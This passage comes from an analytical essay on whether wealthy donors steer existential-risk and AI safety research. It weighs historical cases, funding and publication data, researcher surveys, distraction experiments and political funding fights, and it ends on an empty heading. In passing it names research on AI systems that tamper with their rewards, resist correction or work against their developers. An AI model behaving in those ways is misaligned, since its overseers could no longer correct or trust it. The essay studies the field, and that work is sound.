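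Some of the donors had business interests at stake. Manne recalled that he emphasised antitrust law, the rules against monopolies, when he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, and that all eleven paid. But the study had only about 100 usable antitrust cases and found no clear effect in that area.

Courts assign cases to appeal judges largely at random, and judges who had taken the course did not write more opinions on economics cases than other judges did. The course therefore changed their conclusions but not the topics they wrote about. It worked through persuasion, since federal judges have jobs for life and had no grant to lose. The course stayed within mainstream economics, and its lecturers included liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson. But the liberals often covered basics, and one regular instructor remarked that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is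 hardly dangerous." Conservatives taught the more contentious sessions, and with more conviction.

A donor to an AI safety training programme can likewise pay for honest teaching and still affect what people believe by choosing what is taught. But applicants probably worry about AI already, so there are fewer minds to change. They also choose their own research topics afterwards, whereas judges can't choose their cases. The economic approach to law was growing anyway, and the course had its largest effect on judges' language in the early years, when the ideas were less familiar, so the donors may mainly have sped up its spread.

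### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, moved the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from racial violence to education. The NAACP was the leading American civil-rights organisation of its time, and the fund admired it. Francis calls the fund's influence on its agenda "movement capture".

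Charles Garland at first refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to the economic system that had produced it. When the money went into a fund in 1922, he told the directors not to control the policies of the groups they supported. The NAACP was then mainly fighting lynching, and the fund gave it $2,500, and later another $865.50, to publicise an anti-lynching bill. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and recorded which issues came up. Until 1931, racial violence took up more of the board's attention than labour, voting or education. After that, education became prominent.

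Francis traces the change to a decision in May 1929, when the fund stopped accepting applications and its directors began to design projects themselves. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only black director, had advised them in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first and had listed school funding last. The directors' committee on black Americans, which included Johnson, now proposed a programme of about $300,000. The smallest item in its budget was $10,000 for the campaign against lynching.

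The fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, then pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White delayed, asked Johnson for advice and finally sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding that he had "no pride of authorship". In 1930 the directors voted 6–5 to spend $100,000 on lawsuits about schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The programme no longer covered racial violence. Before the Garland Fund, the NAACP had never had a foundation grant or a donor who gave $1,000 or more, so White could hardly refuse.

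This is better evidence of steering than a count of topics, because the letters show what the NAACP's leaders wanted before the money arrived. But Francis also records other reasons for the final focus on schools. The Depression cut the value of the fund's investments, and the fund eventually approved only $10,000, with perhaps another $10,000 to follow. In 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided this was too little for two national campaigns and chose education.

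The legal historian John Fabian Witt has suggested instead that the NAACP co-opted the Garland Fund, a suggestion he returns to in Balkinization's *Ten arguments in Radical Fund part 2* (2025). Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) announced a debate between him and Francis, "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?". According to ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund*, Witt's book credits the fund with supporting both the early campaign against lynching and the later plan to attack segregation in court.

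Johnson's two roles make the question hard to settle. As a director of the fund, he may have been giving way to richer colleagues or using their money for a plan that the NAACP could accept. White's remark about authorship could express resentment, or he could have been tactful because he was close to getting the largest grant in his organisation's history. But when asked about the NAACP's work on labour, White had given a list that began with racial violence and left out education, which fits Francis's account better.

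A donor doesn't need a business interest to move an organisation away from its own priorities. The Garland Fund did this to the NAACP, although the fund sold nothing and its founder wanted to destroy capitalism. The NAACP was in a weak position simply because it had few other donors to turn to, and many existential-risk centres are in a similar position. But the NAACP's leaders wanted to work on something else, while the founders of the Future of Humanity Institute already wanted to study extinction.

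The lawsuits over schools led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Francis believes the ruling would never have happened without the fund's money, and that the same grant helped push racial violence off the NAACP's agenda for decades.

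## What does the evidence show about existential-risk research itself?

Francis could read what the NAACP's board discussed before and after the Garland Fund's money arrived. The equivalent test for existential-risk research would require knowing what the field would publish if other people paid for it, which nobody can observe. We can instead compare grants with publications, and researchers whom technology donors pay with researchers whom they don't. These comparisons count against the idea that centres simply study whatever their donors favour, but they provide much less evidence about selection. A large experiment on the distraction claim found that reading about extinction doesn't reliably make people less worried about present harms, though it couldn't test the effect on grants or laws.

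### Grants compared with research topics

AI safety received about 85% of the money that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and biological threats in 2024, and about 84% in 2025. The field's donors give much less to research on nuclear war and climate change, although Longview supports some nuclear work and Tallinn's fund has announced a small climate round. A centre whose research matched this funding would work mainly on AI, with some work on pandemics and very little on climate change.

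CSER doesn't fit that prediction. Its four listed research areas are biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the general management of extreme technological risk. In 2024 its home page advertised a public lecture on the law of ecosystem collapse and a comment piece on rules for reaching net zero. Tallinn, who co-founded the centre, directs most of his own giving to AI, so his priorities alone can't explain the environmental work. Nuclear war is not listed as a separate area, so CSER is a better counterexample on climate than on nuclear weapons.

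The same home page announced that a CSER researcher, Alexandru Marcoci, had won money from an Open Philanthropy programme for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. A donor may therefore have added AI work to the centre without removing anything. The headings don't show how many people work under each, and different funders may pay for different areas. A count of CSER's papers by risk, and by the funders named in their acknowledgements, would be much better evidence.

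Donors could also change the field's mix of topics without changing any centre's agenda. Suppose two centres are the same size, and one spends a quarter of its effort on AI while the other works only on AI. AI then makes up 62.5% of their combined work. If a donor triples the size of the second centre, the figure rises to 81%, and both directors can still truthfully say that nobody changed their agendas.

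### What AI companies study when they pay

AI companies also fund safety research, so their papers give some idea of what a different funder would support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 24% about interpretability. None dealt with controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, which is the speciality of Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. Nor did any deal specifically with the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

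The companies' favourite topic is commercially useful, since training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful. The source of funding therefore seems to affect which topics AI safety researchers study. But Redwood's staff may have wanted to study control regardless of who funded them, which would be a selection effect, and the companies may have studied control without publishing the work. The companies' priorities may also have changed, since more than two years have passed.

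Specialists don't seem to dismiss the neglected topics. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which of 105 technical topics mattered most and would benefit from an extra $10 million. Research on interacting AI systems consistently scored well, but only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and some scores rest on three or four raters.

Both projects cover only technical research on severe or large-scale harm. Neither could have noticed that a study of data labellers' pay was missing.

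### What 383 papers on AI safety are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined the common belief that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two large databases of academic research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also looked for related work the search had missed, starting from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts of those that looked relevant, and kept 383. To qualify, a paper had to present safe AI as part of its purpose and offer lessons beyond one narrow application.

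One review sorted peer-reviewed papers on AI safety into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example a classifier that makes mistakes when its input is corrupted. Many others were about people's inability to monitor what a system is doing. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered problems such as systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and a few of its papers discussed extinction directly. By this count, most of the work addresses ordinary engineering problems.

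The search terms partly explain that result. Engineers call almost any method "robust" if it copes with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise. It also stopped on 1 November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that "AI safety" covers far more than existential risk, but weaker evidence about what the existential-risk centres produce.

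Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review can't show whether donors influenced which risks the papers covered, because it recorded each paper's year, citations and authors' affiliations but not its funders. Suppose public bodies had funded 350 of the papers and technology donors had funded the other 33, all about extinction. The field as a whole would look just as varied, even though the donors had funded only work on extinction.

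### The divide between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 relevant papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

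They then mapped who had written papers with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. About half of these authors had matched terms from both fields. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of no more than five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The divide is therefore real, but less stark than it appears from the 83.1% figure.

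Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific people at the centre, rather than from the divide between the two fields.

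The balance between safety and ethics papers depends on the choice of conferences, so their nearly equal numbers may be weak evidence that donors haven't crowded out ethics research. Two of the three specialist conferences focus on ethics, and they supplied 1,473 papers to the original collection, while the third, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 130.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to separate "funding streams", but they collected no data on funders. Different training, methods and university departments could produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether people funded by technology donors collaborate across the divide less than similar people without that funding.

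### Before and after a donor arrives

The Future of Humanity Institute turned towards AI before the large gifts from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a year before Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute and three years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to Bostrom's institute. Those gifts can't have caused the turn, though they may have allowed the institute to hire more people to work on AI.

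The institute's research for the insurer Amlin, which Sandberg did not consider a natural fit, is a clearer sign of a donor steering research. Amlin probably did change what the institute studied, but it wasn't a technology donor, and the topic had little to do with existential risk.

MIRI calls for a halt to AI development even though its largest named donor has refused to fund a group that campaigns for one, which counts against the idea that donors dictate conclusions. But a donor can't use money that a centre has already received to keep it quiet, and a centre that needed its funding renewed next year might have been more careful.

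Good Ventures' withdrawal from several topics in 2024 is a more promising test, because the reasons Moskovitz gave concerned the donors and not a loss of interest among researchers. If publications fell on the topics it dropped but not on those it still funded, the loss of money would be the likely cause. Research can take years to appear in print, so any effect may only now be starting to show.

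### Do other AI researchers share the worry?

If donors had manufactured the fear of extinction, most AI researchers they don't fund would probably not share it. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times. For the latest survey, it wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that about 10% replied and that the analysis covered 1,580 people.

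AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

People inside the field are even more worried. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Unlike the earlier question, this one set a deadline and did not mention AI as the cause. But selection would produce such a gap, because people who think the danger is high are more likely to make it their career, and donors are more likely to fund them.

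The trend doesn't closely follow funding. In the first survey, in 2016, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the same median for the 2023 survey, even though Open Philanthropy had made hundreds of millions of dollars in AI safety grants between the two. The median then doubled in about a year, while AI systems were improving quickly. A change in the technology explains this pattern more easily than a change in funding.

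The low response rate is a serious weakness, because worried people may be keener to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large such an effect can be. Its survey put a similar question to an audience at Harvard before a discussion of the subject, and the mean answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts' invitation went to a much broader group, but a simple calculation is still useful. If the 90% who didn't reply would have given answers half as high on average, the mean for everyone would be

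0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 9.15% ≈ 10%

That would still be a high estimate for a disaster of this size. The wording of questions also affects the answers. The same researchers predicted that machines will probably outperform people at every task by 2042, but that it would take until 2098 before every occupation could be automated.

AI Impacts has itself received grants from Open Philanthropy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader defends its methods and attributes doubts about its credibility to misunderstandings. Even a perfect survey couldn't show that researchers would worry as much without the donors, who have also paid for courses, campaigns and journalism that these researchers may have encountered.

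Other surveys suggest that experts don't divide neatly into people who fear extinction and people who care about present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five they expected to do the worst harm within five years were dangerous capabilities; competition between developers; weapons and cyberattacks; concentrated power; and false information. Concentrated power and false information are standard subjects in AI ethics.

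The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe in that period. Catastrophe here meant something much less severe than extinction, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which most respondents saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how it affects society. Almost 40% of them still wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

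### Four kinds of distraction

One common version of the distraction claim is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and could also have caused the talk of extinction. They add that more investment wouldn't necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms.

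The chain also differs according to whose attention is at stake.

| Kind of attention | What is scarce | What would count as distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' concern | Very little, since one person can worry about both | People take present harms less seriously after reading about extinction |
| Press coverage | Space and reporters' time | Editors drop stories about present harms |
| Research money | The budgets of particular donors | A donor funds extinction research who would otherwise have funded labour research |
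| Lawmakers' time | Hearings, staff and votes | Laws on present harms fail, weaken or wait |

A result for one row doesn't tell us the results for the others. Readers might still worry about biased hiring tools while their representatives spend the year on runaway AI, or lawmakers might pass a strict law on hiring tools while newspapers write only about extinction.

### Readers' concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in the first row with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers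 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

The headlines about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

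In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the P-value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with an uncorrected P-value of 0.45. Those two numbers imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If headlines about extinction distract people from present harms, the effect is probably small.

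Reading five headlines is weaker exposure than following the news for years, though. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas an editor with room for one story has to choose. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the result is evidence against the distraction of individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulation are diverted.

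Extinction may not hold readers' interest enough to distract them from much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

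### Press coverage and public interest

Press coverage is harder to judge because its total volume has grown. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one year, 40 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 90 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 40% to 30%. Whether concern about extinction reduced coverage of present harms depends on what the editors would have printed otherwise.

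Google searches are an indirect measure of the result. Extinction risk received unusual attention in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter. Searches for most leading AI ethics researchers and organisations were at least as common afterwards as before. Several of these researchers also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

Interest in AI as a whole was rising, which could hide some distraction. In a simple statistical model that allows for this, searches about extinction had no clear effect on searches for most of the ethics topics. They were linked to fewer searches about AI and copyright, and to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. These changes could have had other causes, such as a lawsuit or a new product in the same week.

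### Research money

Grants for work on AI's present harms grew after spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Over the same period, Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, and in 2025 the Humanity AI initiative promised $500 million.

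These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but the money might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also mainly cover foundations that were never likely to pay for extinction research. It matters more what Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have done with the money they gave to AI safety. They spend heavily on global health, so their AI grants may have taken more money from malaria nets than from studies of contract labour.

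### Lawmakers' time

Discussion of human extinction did reach governments. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, writes in *Big bang, low bar* that people discussed it in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament during 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better.

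American policy in the same months looks different, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very powerful systems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

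AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks talk of existential risk has succeeded in distracting from AI's present dangers. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, to make present ones look small and to make it seem that only their companies can control what they have created.

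Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in official language. He writes that government documents on AI risk, such as one from the United States in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

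This shows how quickly the warning spread, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain the timing by itself. Officials had also met the idea before. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, and advised that it should have little effect on current policy. Companies could also have lobbied against the AI Act even if nobody had talked about extinction.

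Historians of the sugar industry could quote its internal documents, but Kayser-Bril has none from AI companies. He thinks executives are more likely to have noticed a useful story than to have secretly agreed on a plan. His argument is also about companies, so he could be right about OpenAI's motives even if the donors behind the research centres had no part in the strategy.

An earlier AlgorithmWatch paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), bears more directly on the donors. It argues that longtermist calculations are bound to put present harms last because they count all future generations. It cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety as a sign of where resources go. This is a fair objection to strict longtermists, but Moskovitz and Tuna's health grants suggest that they aren't strict longtermists.

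Loi and his co-authors also give an example from the Senate. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who in 2023 became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's forums on AI policy. The fellowship gave someone paid by a donor direct access to an important lawmaker, but only one of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios", while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

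## Should the source of the money change how far the warnings are believed?

Readers should usually give less weight to a warning from a centre that depends on one worried donor than to the same warning from a centre without such a donor. The funding doesn't make the warning false, although people on several sides of American AI politics now treat funding as if it settled the question.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

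In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a network of effective altruist billionaires, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports for Fortune that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's totals and on a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

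The poll is poor evidence for his claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. A better test would compare Americans who had encountered the funded messages with similar Americans who hadn't.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that worry leaders across the political spectrum. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

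A British experiment partly supports Adelstein. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and that extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also reports that PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. If donors paid for warnings about extinction to turn the public against AI, they don't seem to have chosen the harm most likely to make people act.

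Public concern about extinction may have grown since. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on Twitter that drew more than 173 million views. In polling from later that month, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The pollster, David Shor, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. The resignation apparently raised public concern more than years of grants had, but the grants may have prepared the audience.

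Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", because some alarming foreign campaigns turned out to have reached hardly anyone. That distinction matters here because Sacks has plenty of evidence that donors spent money but very little that it changed what Americans think.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

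In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected him of backing some of the non-profits that also objected. At least seven of them received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

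*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes OpenAI's demands on the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. OpenAI wanted to know all the watchdog's funding sources, with dates and amounts, and to see its documents about OpenAI's structure. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but that OpenAI could have looked up his tax return, which showed an income of less than $75,000.

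Encode, a three-person policy group, had helped to draft SB 53, a Californian law on AI transparency. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, conceded that a request limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have been in good faith. But in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says that while lawmakers were still debating the bill, OpenAI also demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

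Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a search for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both deny that Musk funds them.

The question about Musk had some basis, since he had given FLI, another recipient, at least $10 million. But a list of donors would have answered it without the lobbying correspondence. The court had doubts too. Field reports that a judge reconsidered how much evidence OpenAI could seek after seeing the scope of its requests. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company at the end of August.

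The inquiry did some damage whatever its purpose. Johnston couldn't find an insurer willing to cover his organisation against legal costs, and at least one that refused cited the dispute. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, objected publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

The subpoenas also worried people who might seek money from the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons for unease about the foundation. A group hoping for a grant has some reason not to criticise the company publicly.

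Musk lost the case in May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). As for the restructuring, the non-profits' objection would have been just as sound or as weak even if Musk had funded all of it.

### Who pays for the attacks on AI safety?

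Johnston has since made the opposite charge in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), saying that people close to the AI industry drive much of the campaign against safety advocates. He collected over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became more common straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the industry supports.

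Johnston's evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Sacks's. He used keyword searches to find accounts promoting these attacks, so we can't tell from his collection what share of all criticism they produced. A resignation that millions read about would also have made many industry figures post at once without anyone organising them. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also has a stake in the quarrel, because OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation.

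Both sides pay online creators. According to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the message of a group called Build American AI that Chinese AI is a threat. WIRED (2026) discovered the campaign because an agency invited one of the magazine's reporters to take part. Sample lines for creators included a warning that China might take data "from me and my kids".

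On the other side, ControlAI, a British safety non-profit, paid for collaborations with popular YouTube channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Both groups clearly bought an audience, but view counts don't show that anyone changed their mind.

The safety side did worse on openness in one important case. Public First Action, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, can keep its donors secret. It passes money to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising but must name their donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes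 that the $5.5 million or more Public First Action had sent to its super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the group declined to name.

| Group | What it campaigns for | Donors known when Transformer wrote | What remained undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | AI safeguards | Anthropic | Who supplied at least $5.5 million for its super PACs |
| Leading the Future | Industry-friendly rules | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, and others | None of its direct donors |
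| Build American AI | Industry-friendly federal rules | Leading the Future | Probably some other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | The Trump administration's approach to AI | None | All donors |

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, gave $500,000 to Public First Action's super PACs, more than any other named individual. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. Such arrangements are common in Washington, but Public First Action lists transparency among its main demands on AI companies. Leading the Future's openness is also limited, since Brockman gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections.

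These are campaign groups, not research centres. Voters have good reason to want the missing names, but couldn't use them to work out whether an AI system can escape human control.

### When the origin of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is a very unreliable source for chemistry, but chemists still have to judge the structure by experiments.

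Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) comes close to the fallacy when it attacks METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. It complains that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that the non-profit works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the American government. Neither fact shows that METR's measurements are wrong. Adelstein made the same point about donors when he told Roytburg that some rich people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it".

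The source of the money matters to someone who can't check the claim. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need replacing, and he will earn $600 if she agrees. She could ignore his motives if she were able to inspect the brakes herself, but she isn't, so she has to ask how likely he would be to say this if the brakes were fine. Most readers of a paper on runaway AI can't check its claims either, so they have the same reason to consider who funded it.

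### How much should a funded warning count?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI danger is real. An independent centre would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it is real, and with probability 0.3 if it isn't. The centre then issues a warning. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new belief should be

P(real | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

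Now suppose the centre's funding makes it likely to warn even when there is no danger, with probability 0.8. The same warning gives

P(real | warning) = 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

The warning is now very weak evidence, so the reader's belief rises only slightly above 20%. It would fall only if the centre were more likely to warn when the danger was imaginary than when it was real, and a donor's liking for warnings doesn't cause that. A critic who shows that money has biased a centre therefore returns her belief to about 20%, but he needs evidence about the danger itself to lower it further.

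The same calculation applies to people whose income depends on reassuring others. Suppose an AI company that fears regulation would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it weren't.

| Who speaks | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent centre | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
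| Centre whose funding encourages warnings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Company that loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 79% | 15% |

The company's silence hardly reassures anyone, but a warning from it would be very persuasive. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is similarly somewhat more credible because the site's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

The probability of 0.8 need not come from dishonesty. Suppose ten researchers study the danger separately, and each would sincerely warn with probability 0.3 if it weren't real. The chance that at least one of them warns is

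1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A donor who wants a warning can almost always find a researcher who already believes it and fund only that person's work. A reader who sees only that work should raise her belief in the warning from 20% to about 20.5%. If Ana is one of the ten, the reader can learn little from her paper, however sincere she is, without knowing what the other nine thought. This is why surveys of researchers whom the donors don't fund are so useful.

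The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan attack on journalism grants, says that the Tarbell Center, which also runs the fellowship for AI reporters, pays an average of more than $7,600 for each story it supports. Tarbell answers such criticism by saying that an independent panel judges the proposals and that donors are not involved. The article rightly objects that whoever chooses the proposals has influenced the coverage before any reporter starts writing. But it doesn't compare the funded stories with the rejected ones or show that any of them was wrong.

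Selection also weakens some warnings that seem to go against the speaker's interest. Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster. Giving up his job is good evidence that he means it, but AI companies have thousands of employees, and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger weren't real. Johnston reports that over 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing development in July 2026. That is more informative, though it would also help to know how many declined.

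### Is talk of doom a form of marketing?

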